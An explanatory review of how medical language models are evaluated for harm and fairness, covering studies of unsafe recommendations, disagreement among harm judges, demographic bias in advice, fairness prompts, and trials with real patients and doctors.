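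The researchers scored the plans with a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to serious actions. Precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A plan with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 score of 64%, so a cautious plan with large gaps can't score well.

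Access to AI significantly improved the physicians' scores, but many made little use of it. Only 72 of the 101 sent the assistant any messages, and those 72 averaged 1.8 per case. Physicians often left out appropriate actions that the assistant had suggested. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the assistant, evidently because they and the model missed different things.

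Comparing physicians who used the assistant with those who didn't gives weaker evidence than comparing the randomised conditions, because physicians chose when to use it and may have used it for different kinds of cases. The study also scored written plans, so it can't show how many patients would have avoided an injury.

### What makes radiology answers safer?

A hospital that wants fewer dangerous answers can buy a larger model, give its model reference material, or pay for more computing time per question. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked in advance which wrong answers could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement. The paper calls choosing one of these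 answers a high-risk error.

They tested 34 open models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters under six conditions:

- the question alone
- the question with a short explanation by the radiologist, who knew the correct answer
- the same explanation with one distracting sentence added
- passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, found in a single search
- a report from a system that searched Radiopaedia in several steps
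- as many retrieved passages as the model could take in

The table shows averages across the models. "Confident high-risk errors" are dangerous wrong answers that a model gave consistently when asked the same question repeatedly. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Material supplied | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident high-risk errors | High-risk share of wrong answers |
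|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
| Explanation with distraction | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| Multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |
| Maximum text | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 41% |

Between 40% and 47% of wrong answers were high-risk under every condition (last column), so dangerous errors mostly became rarer as errors in general did. The clearest exception is the move from a single search to a multi-step one, which raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but also raised high-risk errors by 0.7 points, or between one and two extra dangerous answers per model on 200 questions. Wind and colleagues conclude that safety did not track accuracy, which seems stronger than these results support.

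More worryingly, the multi-step search raised accuracy by 4.6 points compared with giving the models no material, but it did not reduce confident high-risk errors and made them more frequent in 18 of the 34 models. Models gave nearly the same answer every time, even when it was dangerous, so a hospital couldn't catch many of these errors by asking a question several times and flagging differing answers.

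The researchers also report that the material supplied explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, compared with 8% for the model's family, such as Llama or Qwen. The material's share is inflated by two of the six conditions, which practically gave the models the answer. Across the other four, high-risk errors ranged only from 9.6% to 12.0%. Family is also a poor proxy for size, because one family can include both small and large models. Size differences within families fall into the 43% of the variation that neither factor nor their combination explained.

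Two groups of models in the study show that systems with nearly equal accuracy can differ in how many high-risk errors they make. Each group had three models that decided by majority vote, without reference material. The group of mid-sized models got 27 of the 200 questions wrong, and 9 of those errors were high-risk. The group of larger models got 29 wrong, and 15 of those errors were high-risk.

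Comparing answers from the three larger models would also not have caught every error, because all three chose the same wrong answer on 14 questions. In NOHARM, having one model review another's plan could reduce harm, but only when the final reviewer was a strong model. Teams of models from different companies did better than teams from a single company.

### A right diagnosis by an unsafe route

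Both of these tests score one answer to one question, but a hospital patient's care depends on a series of decisions. If a model recommends discharging a patient with an unstable heart condition on Monday but correctly identifies the condition on Thursday, a test of the final diagnosis counts this as a success.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 300 cases in stages to find such failures. The cases were 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from a US hospital database and 108 teaching cases. At each stage, the model saw only what doctors could have known by then and had to recommend tests, treatment and next steps. In a sample of cases, reviewers with clinical backgrounds rated the potential harm of each decision from 0 to 3, and a decision rated 2 or 3 counted as potentially unsafe. The reviewers knew the final diagnosis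 but had to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time.

| Source of cases | Runs with an acceptable diagnosis that included an unsafe decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 42.9–66.9% |
| US database | 76.2% | 59.5–87.5% |
| Teaching cases | 39.6% | 25.8–55.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese admissions, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision. Only about 59% of all its runs therefore reached an acceptable diagnosis without one. Gemma 3 27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but also made potentially unsafe decisions more often, so a hospital that chose between them on diagnosis alone would pick the less safe model. As in NOHARM, omissions were the main problem, and missed time-critical actions were the most common type of failure, at 42.0%.

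These percentages partly reflect the number of decisions. If each decision independently had a 20% chance of being unsafe, 59% of four-decision sequences would include at least one unsafe decision. The researchers also give no comparable rate for the patients' own doctors, who presumably made some unsafe decisions too. The results show that the final diagnosis is a poor measure of safety, but not that the models were less safe than usual care.

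The second half of the study tested what happens when someone corrects the model. The researchers stopped 150 runs at the first serious error and compared a bare instruction to reconsider with feedback that explained the problem, gave the right action and justified it.

| Feedback | Original error resolved | New unsafe problem within the next two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to reconsider | 24.8% | 19.7% |
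| Explanation and corrected action | 73.6% | 30.2% |

The explanation worked far better than a bare rejection at fixing the original error, but new errors followed it more often, a side effect of steering. The confidence interval for the difference in new errors is wide, from 2 to 19 percentage points. The new errors included claims that the current evidence didn't support, which were also more common after an explanation. Chen, Jiang and colleagues think that models kept following the correction after new test results had made it out of date. A doctor who corrects a model should therefore check later whether it is still relying on outdated facts.

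### Average scores and worst cases

An average over hundreds of questions can also hide one disastrous answer. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers by red teaming, or trying to make a system fail before it is used in practice. They gave 11 models 690 medical scenarios, some with misleading details, missing context or altered patient characteristics, and scored each response from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the models.

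| Model | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.1 had a much higher average than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a far older model, but failed at least one scenario completely. One complete failure in 690 lowers the average by less than 0.002, so readers can't detect it from the average.

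Feier and colleagues argue that the lowest score and the spread of scores are better guides to clinical safety than the average. But the lowest score is unstable because it can depend on one response to one scenario, and it tends to fall as the model faces more scenarios. A zero for a billing question is also less alarming than a zero for chest pain. A more reliable measure would be the share of responses below a safety limit, reported separately for scenarios where a mistake could kill someone. The researchers all work for John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company, and the models they tested are now old.

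HealthBench, an OpenAI test, scores answers to health conversations against rubrics, or lists of criteria, written by physicians. Unlike multiple-choice questions, rubrics can cover omissions and unsafe advice as well as factual accuracy. But a total score combines different kinds of failure. Suppose a rubric awards up to 20 points for useful content and deducts 8 for telling someone with a possible heart attack to wait before seeking care. An answer that earns 18 points but gives this advice scores 10, the same as a short, safe answer that earns 10 points with no deductions.

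A successor, HealthBench Professional, uses real conversations with clinicians, so its questions should be closer to actual work. But as Chen, Jiang and colleagues point out, rubric tests of this kind rate single responses, not the series of decisions a patient goes through. A higher HealthBench score shows that a model's answers are better on average, but a hospital would still need to see how many answers lost points for dangerous advice.

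### How well do judges of harm agree?

All of these rates depend on somebody's view of what counts as harmful, and the judges often disagreed.

| Test | Who judged harm | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Three physicians per action | Ratings within two points of each other for 95.5% of clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions |
| Wind and colleagues | One radiologist, with a second as a check | Same high-risk label for 59.8% of answer options |
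| Chen, Jiang and colleagues | Three reviewers per decision, and a senior physician for large disagreements | Kappa of 0.16 among ten reviewers in a pilot |
| Feier and colleagues | GPT-5, with people checking 10% of responses | People changed a "substantial fraction" of the scores they checked |

The 95.5% agreement among physicians in NOHARM is less impressive than it looks, because ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The physicians therefore agreed much more clearly on what to do than on how harmful it would be not to do it. Severe ratings had to be unanimous, so the severe harm rates are conservative.

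On the radiology questions, the two radiologists agreed on only 59.8% of the answer options when judging which were high-risk. The first radiologist marked a third of the options as high-risk, and two people who each marked a third at random would agree on about 56%. The main results use only the first radiologist's labels, so the comparisons between conditions are consistent, but another radiologist might have found a very different rate of dangerous errors. In the study of decision routes, the three senior physicians who settled disagreements also co-authored the paper.

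Language models are cheaper judges, but they are poor at rating how harmful something is. In the study of decision routes, the automatic judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians, so the researchers based their main results on the clinicians' ratings. GPT-5 made the opposite mistake in the red-teaming study, overrating responses whose sympathetic tone hid a missing safety step. *No-Harm-Jury* cites research in which agreement between language models on absolute scores was close to chance, and proposes using a panel of them. A panel can average out errors particular to one model, but not errors that all its members share.

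NOHARM's automatic grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.78. Physicians had already rated the harm of every action, so the grader had the easier task of identifying which actions an answer contained. A hospital could divide the work the same way to automate its safety tests.

Even unanimous judges would have to decide how many mild harms equal a severe one. This is a value judgement, like deciding how to weigh one kind of error against another in triage. Wu and colleagues chose weights of 1, 8 and 24 because these kept the ranking of models stable, not because patients or doctors had said that one severe harm was as bad as 24 mild ones.

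### Have stronger models reduced harm overall?

There is a good case that more accurate models do less harm. NOHARM included an imaginary adviser that only offered reassurance and recommended no action. It caused severe harm in about 29% of cases, more than any of the models. On a subset of 30 cases, the best model scored 9.7 points higher on safety than ten internal medicine physicians, although the physicians scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. In the radiology results, conditions that made models much more accurate also made dangerous errors much rarer. Patients in many places also wait a long time to see a specialist, and getting an imperfect answer today may be safer than waiting three months for a perfect one.

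Doing nothing is a weak standard for comparison, because a doctor had already decided that each of these patients needed a specialist's advice. Some models still did worse than that in total severe errors. The two worst made about 40, while the imaginary adviser that did nothing made 29. These two models made severe errors in fewer cases than the adviser did, but they averaged at least 1.8 severe errors in each affected case.

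It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from models being newer or larger. In the first version of NOHARM, none of a model's age, size or ability to reason before answering significantly predicted its safety score. But those models had all come out within about a year, too short a period to rule out a longer trend.

Better models could also make doctors less careful. Wu and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it, which may grow as errors become rarer. Suppose a model makes 40 severe errors per 1,000 answers and doctors catch half of them, so 20 reach patients. Its replacement makes 25, but doctors have learned to trust it and catch only a tenth, so 22 or 23 reach patients. To find out whether an upgrade has helped, a hospital has to count the errors that remain after staff review the advice.

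## Do patients receive equal treatment, and can steering help?

A hospital can measure how much harm a model does by counting the errors that remain after staff review, but a total doesn't show which patients are harmed. A new model could halve the number of injuries and still leave most of the remaining ones in a single group of patients. To detect this, evaluators have to compare groups, or change a patient's background and see whether the advice changes.

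### How to measure unequal treatment

In a counterfactual test, the evaluator changes one attribute of the patient, such as race or income, and leaves the rest of the case alone. Models sometimes change their answers even when the case stays the same, so the evaluator also needs to repeat identical prompts:

counterfactual change = share of answers that differ after the attribute changes − share that differ on a plain repeat

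If 12% of answers change when the patient's race is switched from white to Black, and 7% change when the same prompt is repeated, race accounts for about 5 percentage points. The evaluator should also record the direction of the changes, because moving ten patients to more urgent care and ten to less urgent care gives neither group an advantage. *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) also compares the models' explanations, since a model may give two patients the same answer for different reasons.

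A counterfactual test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. The gap in sensitivity does:

sensitivity gap = sensitivity in group A − sensitivity in group B

If a model catches 90% of heart attacks in men and 80% in women, the gap is 10 points, but the model misses twice the share of heart attacks in women (20% versus 10%). Evaluators also need the false-alarm rates for men and women, since the model may catch more heart attacks in men only because it refers more men.

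A gap in harm is the difference between groups in expected harm per patient. A model can have the same sensitivity for two groups but cause different harm if the cases it misses are mostly strokes in one group and mostly minor infections in the other. The same mistake can also do more harm to a patient who has no doctor to notice it.

These measures can give different results. A model that reads X-rays might miss more disease in women even though nobody tells it the patient's sex. Changing "man" to "woman" in the prompt might not reveal this, because the problem is how well the model reads the images.

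### When should advice differ?

Equal treatment can mean different advice for patients with different risks. Suppose that a certain kind of chest pain signals a heart attack in 1% of 25-year-olds and 12% of 75-year-olds. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the referral threshold is about 9%, so only the older patient needs to go to the emergency department. If a blood test then puts both patients' risk at 12%, both need to go.

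An attribute can therefore justify different advice if it changes the probability of disease, the likely effects of treatment or what the patient wants. Being a hospital donor changes none of these. Any difference in advice should be no larger than the evidence supports.

Race is a harder case, because it can be associated with disease through poverty, housing or earlier poor care without causing the disease. *Same child, different risk* cites research in which four commercial models repeated harmful, debunked claims about racial differences. A model that has learned such a claim may appear to be adjusting for risk when it is only repeating an error.

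### Equal thresholds, unequal misses

A hospital can use accurate probabilities and apply the same threshold to everyone, yet still miss far more cases in one group. In this invented example, 100 of the 1,000 people in each group have the condition.

| Stated risk | Group A: people | Group A: with the condition | Group B: people | Group B: with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
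| 10% | 0 | 0 | 400 | 40 |
| 4% | 0 | 0 | 500 | 20 |
| 2.5% | 800 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The stated risks are well calibrated in both groups but less informative in group B. Perhaps those patients have shorter medical records or describe their symptoms through an interpreter, so the model has less information about them.

If the hospital considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, it should refer everyone whose risk is above 20%. It then finds 80 of the 100 cases in group A but only 40 in group B. Referring the people in group B with a 10% risk would find another 40 cases and close the gap, but it would add 360 false alarms. The hospital considers 40 missed cases only as bad as 160 false alarms, so by its own standard the extra referrals would do more harm than good.

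The hospital could also close the gap by missing more cases in group A, which would help nobody. A better remedy is to learn more about group B, for example by asking another question or giving a cheap test to the 400 people in the middle.

Such gaps also occur in real models. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested CheXzero, which learned to read chest X-rays by matching them with written reports. On 666 X-rays from Stanford, its AUROCs for three findings were 0.92 to 0.94, and it matched or outperformed three radiologists. But its miss rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. In a Spanish collection of X-rays, its miss rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The largest difference was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules.

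The researchers used one threshold for all patients, chosen to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity. In the largest collection, from Boston, the model raised false alarms less often in the groups where it missed illness more often. Group B in the invented example shows the same pattern. Part of CheXzero's gap may therefore come from the shared threshold. If so, separate thresholds could narrow the gap but increase false alarms.

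A model like CheXzero would still have information about a patient's race if the prompt left it out. A simple classifier could identify Black patients from CheXzero's internal data with an AUROC of 0.78, while the radiologists did little better than chance at identifying race. The 2025 journal version of the study suggests that this hidden information, along with visible medical devices, might contribute to the missed diagnoses.

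### The same symptoms with a different background

In the largest counterfactual test, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave each of 1,000 emergency department cases 32 different patient backgrounds. They collected more than 1.7 million recommendations from nine language models, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). That is about six from each model for each version of a case.

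The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when the case didn't call for it. The largest reported effect was for some LGBTQIA+ groups, for whom the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as for other patients, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. All nine models, both commercial and open, showed these patterns.

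A ratio of six could mean a rise from 1% to 6% or from 10% to 60%, so a hospital would need the underlying rates to judge how many patients are affected. The 1.7 million outputs also come from only 1,000 cases, which limits how many different medical situations they cover.

More care isn't always better. An invasive procedure can injure a patient who didn't need it, and a gay man who comes in with a broken wrist may reasonably resent a psychiatric referral. An evaluator who counted only under-treatment would miss both problems.

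The biases also vary between models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. Qwen recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients but rated women as needing less pain medication. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to underrepresent ethnic minorities in the teaching cases it wrote. A hospital that switched suppliers would therefore have to repeat its equity tests.

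### Choosing between two equal patients

Most of these tests involve one patient at a time. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) required one model, gpt-5-chat-latest, to choose which of two patients would get a limited resource, such as a fast specialist appointment or a place in a home monitoring programme. The system prompt described both patients as having the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. The study varied eight personal attributes in seven scenarios and collected 30,618 choices on 8 October 2025.

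The table shows the effect of changing one attribute. The last column is the change from a 50% chance of selection, averaged over whether the patient appeared first or second.

| Attribute | Compared with | Odds ratio | Change in chance of selection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 16.5 | +30.7 |
| Black | White | 8.1 | +16.3 |
| Asian | White | 4.8 | +12.8 |
| Non-binary | Man | 3.7 | +10.0 |
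| Woman | Man | 2.4 | +6.8 |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 0.23 | −8.9 |
| Unemployed | Hourly or service work | 0.68 | −2.6 |
| High-status job | Hourly or service work | 0.06 | −19.5 |
| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | 0.12 | −19.4 |
| Major donor | Not a donor | 0.09 | −18.0 |

The odds ratios make the effects look larger than they were. An odds ratio of 8.1 would normally raise a 50% chance to 89%, but Black patients' chance rose only to 66%. The main reason is that the model chose whichever patient came first in 76.6% of all comparisons, so the order of the two names mattered more than most facts about the patients.

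In hospitals, wealthy and well-connected patients tend to get faster treatment, whereas this model penalised them. Gandhi and Balas point out that some ethical theories support giving priority to disadvantaged people. But the model's choices didn't consistently fit that principle, because it favoured people in hourly work over the unemployed. It also ranked 90-year-olds below 60-year-olds, which some theories of fairness allow and others reject. There was no medical reason for this age ranking, since the prompt stated that the patients' prognoses were equal.

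The format probably exaggerated the bias. The model couldn't declare a tie, suggest a lottery or ask a clinician to decide, so any detail could serve as a tiebreaker. The results therefore don't show that the model would put a mildly ill Indigenous patient ahead of a seriously ill white one. But the model also gave each patient a priority score from 0 to 100. Equal scores would have been natural for otherwise similar patients, yet Black patients scored 12.9 points higher than white ones. A nurse who saw only the scores might think the Black patients needed care more urgently.

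Higher income helped patients get scans in Omar's test, while a prestigious job counted against them here, so it is also hard to describe language models as simply favouring the rich or the poor. The studies differed in their models, attributes and tasks, and a hospital can't predict the direction of a bias without testing the model on the task it has in mind.

### Changing how a patient writes

Patients also differ in how they express themselves. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *The MedPerturb Dataset* by rewriting messages without intentionally changing their medical content. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, added hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe", or added exclamations such as "wow". Four models (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model) then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at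 home, should come in, or needed tests, a referral or other resources. The researchers put the same questions to 36 medical students.

The models were much more cautious than the students, who recommended care at home about 37 percentage points more often. The researchers also conclude that changes in gender and style affected the models more than they affected the students. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version of a case predicts the answer to the other.

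That measure can understate how consistent the models are. If a model recommended tests for 98 of 100 patients and gave the same answers after the rewording, its mutual information would be only 0.14 bits, because its answers vary so little. Clinicians who recommended tests for half of the patients and changed 10% of their answers would score 0.53 bits, despite being less consistent. The models in the study almost never recommended care at home and almost always recommended resources, so the comparison is weak evidence about stability on those two questions. A count of changed answers would have been clearer.

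A small Llama model wrote the rewordings without a doctor's supervision, and some may also have altered the medical content. For example, a patient who says they "maybe" have chest pain gives weaker evidence of it than one who says they have it. Unlike most counterfactual studies, though, the experiment tests whether two patients with the same illness get different advice because one sounds unsure, even if neither mentions race, sex or income.

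When GPT-4 turned a case into a conversation or a summary, the students recommended more care at home, while the models' advice barely changed on average.

### Tests that found little bias

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reported that 22 of 24 studies found bias, but warned that such studies may be easier to publish. One exception is the ChatGPT Health triage test, which found no significant effect of race or sex.

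A radiology study may be another, although its researchers interpret it differently. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, gave 286 published cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They varied the patient's race and sex, supplied either the images or a written description of them, and used three styles of prompt. They conclude that the models had racial and sex biases.

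The results don't support that conclusion well. Ten of the 216 comparisons between racial groups were statistically significant at the 5% level, but about 11 would be significant by chance. For sex, four of 72 were significant, about as many as chance would produce. The researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons because they didn't want to miss a real difference. With written descriptions, GPT-5 was correct 80.5% to 82.3% of the time, whatever the patient's race or sex.

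A related version of GPT-5 produced the very large differences in Gandhi and Balas's allocation study. One likely reason is that a radiology case contains evidence for a right answer, but no evidence can settle a choice between two equal patients because neither choice is right. A model that diagnoses everyone equally well may therefore still be a poor choice for managing a waiting list.

HospiMedica's *Study Reveals Persistent Race and Gender Bias in Medical AI Models* (2026) reports that two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, still reproduced racial and gender stereotypes in common medical scenarios. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

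### Examples and patient details in the prompt

A skin clinic could try to improve a general-purpose model by adding a few dozen labelled photographs to its prompt. If most of the cancers in those photographs were on light skin, the model might learn to treat dark skin as a sign that a mole is harmless.

*BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested how the examples in a prompt affect predictions for different patient groups, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers kept the number of examples constant but changed how many in each group had the disease. The models predicted disease more often in groups where more of the examples had it. On skin images, this produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between light and dark skin in the share of lesions the models called malignant. On chest X-rays, the largest gap between men and women in predicted cases of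 collapsed lung was about 10 points. The effect may have been smaller because the models were much worse at identifying a patient's sex from an X-ray than at recognising skin tone.

Giving the models examples with the same share of cancers for light and dark skin didn't reliably remove the difference in how often they called lesions malignant. GPT-4o did so about equally often for both groups without examples, but about 10 percentage points more often on dark skin with balanced examples. Gemini's difference was about 20 points without examples and shrank only modestly with balanced ones. GPT-4o's F1 score also rose for dark skin and fell for light skin, even when every example showed light skin.

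The test set had only 52 images of each skin type, 13 of which showed cancer, so a difference of 10 points is about five images. All three models are also old. Still, the experiment shows that a product builder can't assume a prompt is fair just because its examples look balanced.

Adding details about the patient can reduce a disparity. Yang, Liu and colleagues changed CheXzero's question from "Does the patient have pneumonia?" to one that named the patient's group, such as "Does this female patient have pneumonia?" The gaps between groups shrank for lung opacity (a cloudy area on the X-ray) and for X-rays with no abnormal finding, but not for pneumonia. The researchers report that the change preserved overall performance.

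Removing a patient's race or sex from the prompt makes sense when the model uses it as an irrelevant tiebreaker, as in the allocation study. But if the model is less accurate on one group's images, the same information might help it compensate. The right choice can differ even between two diseases on the same X-ray, so a hospital has to compare results by group with and without the information.

### Do fairness instructions work?

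The simplest way to steer a model towards equal treatment is to ask for it in the prompt. In Omar's study, prompting reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases, according to UCSF, but this figure doesn't show how large the reductions were.

A smaller gap in accuracy between patient groups isn't always an improvement. *Case Prompting to Mitigate Large Language Model Bias for ICU Mortality Prediction* (2025) notes that existing methods for reducing bias often make models less accurate. If a model is right for 80% of rich patients and 60% of poor ones, an instruction could close the gap by lowering the first figure to 60%. Evaluators therefore need the accuracy for each group as well as the difference.

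Bhansali (2025) tested what he calls an inoculation prompt, a warning against bias, on epilepsy cases that differed only in the patient's socioeconomic status. Six models gave 480 responses in total. The accuracy and gap in the table are his. The last two columns are estimates of each group's accuracy, assuming equal numbers of responses for both groups.

| Task | Prompt | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Better-served group | Worse-served group |
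|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Ordinary | 36% | 45 | 58.5% | 13.5% |
| Diagnosis | Inoculation | 55% | 27 | 68.5% | 41.5% |
| Treatment | Ordinary | 51% | 25 | 63.5% | 38.5% |
| Treatment | Inoculation | 63% | 8 | 67% | 59% |

On these figures, the prompt helped both groups, and the worse-served group more, so it narrowed the gap without lowering accuracy. But the remaining 27-point gap in diagnosis is large. These figures are also averages, and the effect varied widely between models. The prompt almost eliminated the bias in some and made it worse in others under certain conditions. With an average of only 80 responses per model, some of these differences may be due to chance.

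Horiuchi and colleagues found no significant differences between groups when they told a model to think step by step, and accuracy stayed the same. They suggest that this prompt may also reduce bias. But they found no more significant differences overall than chance would produce, so there may have been no bias for the prompt to remove.

These results don't rule out the possibility that an instruction only hides a gap in treatment. A model told to ignore income might stop mentioning it but still respond to a patient's job or neighbourhood. An evaluator could test this by giving the instruction, removing any direct statement of income and varying only the indirect clues. The allocation study gives a reason for concern. Its system prompt described the patients as medically equal, but the model still treated their jobs and friendships as reasons to choose between them. However, the prompt didn't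 include an instruction to disregard those facts, and a direct instruction might have worked better.

Leaving out irrelevant details such as donor status is more reliable than asking a model to ignore them. But other personal details can be relevant, since a patient's occupation may explain a lung disease and their address may determine whether home care is possible.

### How one prompt can affect every patient

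As Singh and colleagues warned, a biased product prompt reaches every hospital that buys the product. Suppose 50 hospitals use such a product, and each sees 20,000 patients a year. If 30% of the patients belong to one group and 2% of that group have a dangerous condition, the group has 6,000 such cases a year. A prompt that lowers sensitivity for that group by 5 percentage points would cause 300 additional missed cases a year. Each hospital would have only about six of them among its 120 cases, too few to distinguish from chance.

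The same reach makes the problem easier to fix, since one corrected prompt would help patients at all 50 hospitals. But the supplier has to know about the problem first, and it may never learn which patients the product missed.

### What equal answers leave out

A model can pass every counterfactual test by giving everyone the same bad answer, so a wider review also has to assess the content of the answers. Pfohl and colleagues published an early toolbox for this in 2024. It combined questions designed to provoke biased answers, rating forms for human reviewers, and counterfactual comparisons. Gandhi and Balas credit the toolbox with helping to establish counterfactual comparisons as a way to test medical models.

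Language is one of the largest omissions. All the MedPerturb messages are in English, so they can't show whether a patient who writes in Somali gets equally good advice. Translating the cases would be a start, but patients may describe pain differently in another language, which a literal translation wouldn't capture.

A good answer can still be useless to a patient who can't act on it. "See a doctor within 24 hours" is reasonable advice for a patient with a family doctor and a car, but a patient with neither may get no care at all. A more equitable answer would tell that patient about a free clinic or a telephone service while keeping the same level of urgency. Requiring identical answers would rule this out, so a counterfactual test should require the urgency to stay the same but allow the practical help to change.

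Patients also differ in how well they can use a chatbot. Vignettes give the model the same facts about every patient, but real users decide what to mention. Even if a model would treat two patients equally when they write the same message, its steerability gap can be larger for the patient who knows less about which facts matter. The model could narrow this difference by asking about missing details, but a test that allows only one reply would not show this.

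## What happens when doctors and patients use these models?

Even when a model treats every group of patients fairly, how much it helps them depends on what each patient tells it and what they do with the reply. Most tests give a model a complete case and score its answer directly. Trials with real users show how much of the model's ability remains in conversation, and whether doctors catch its mistakes as they are supposed to.

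### Members of the public with a chatbot

In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, nearly 1,300 people worked through medical scenarios online. Doctors wrote the scenarios, which included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly out of breath and exhausted. Participants had to identify the likely condition and choose what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to A&E. One group used a language model, and the control group relied on other sources, such as online searches or their own judgement.

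People using a language model made no better decisions than the control group, even though the models had performed well on standard tests without human users, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. The researchers found that participants often didn't know which facts the model needed, and that the replies often mixed good and bad recommendations that participants struggled to tell apart. The models also gave very different answers to slightly different questions.

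These losses multiply. Suppose that 80% of users mention the decisive symptom, the model gives the right advice to 90% of those who do, and 70% of the people who receive the right advice follow it. If nobody else ends up with the right decision, the overall success rate is:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 50%

A model that gave the right advice 99% of the time would raise this only to 55%. A model whose questions led 95% of users to mention the symptom would raise it to 60%, even if its medical advice were no more accurate. Better questions would close part of what Vafa and colleagues call a steerability gap.

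Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead medical practitioner, warns that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous. The main result is milder. Participants who used a model did no better than the control group, but the university doesn't report that they did worse. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness. A person who is actually short of breath may notice details that a written scenario leaves out, but may also be too frightened to describe them clearly. Companies have released stronger models since the trial, but finding out whether these recover more of the lost information would take another trial with users, because benchmark scores can't show it.

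### A chatbot that interviews patients before an appointment

Google designed its Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) to lead the conversation. It asks about the patient's symptoms and history, chooses further questions based on the diagnoses it is considering, and summarises what it has understood so that the patient can correct it. It suggests possible diagnoses to discuss with a doctor only after that. This targets the first loss in the Oxford trial, because patients don't have to work out for themselves which facts matter.

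*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients chatted with AMIE in the five days before an urgent care appointment, and the analysis covers the 98 who attended. AMIE ran on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models with no medical fine-tuning, so its clinical behaviour came from prompts and the software around the model.

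A doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The doctor had to stop the conversation if the patient or others were at immediate risk of harm, if it caused significant distress, if it could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. Afterwards, the doctor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

No supervisor stopped a conversation, but supervisors did intervene in some cases. In one, a supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency. In another, a supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In a third, a supervisor corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination and five cases that needed clinical clarification, so the version published in *The Lancet* seems to count these events differently.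 Patients received AMIE's advice together with a doctor's, so the study can't show what would have happened with AMIE alone.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated AMIE and the patients' doctors about equally on their diagnoses and the safety of their treatment plans, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript.

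### What 98 conversations without a safety stop can show

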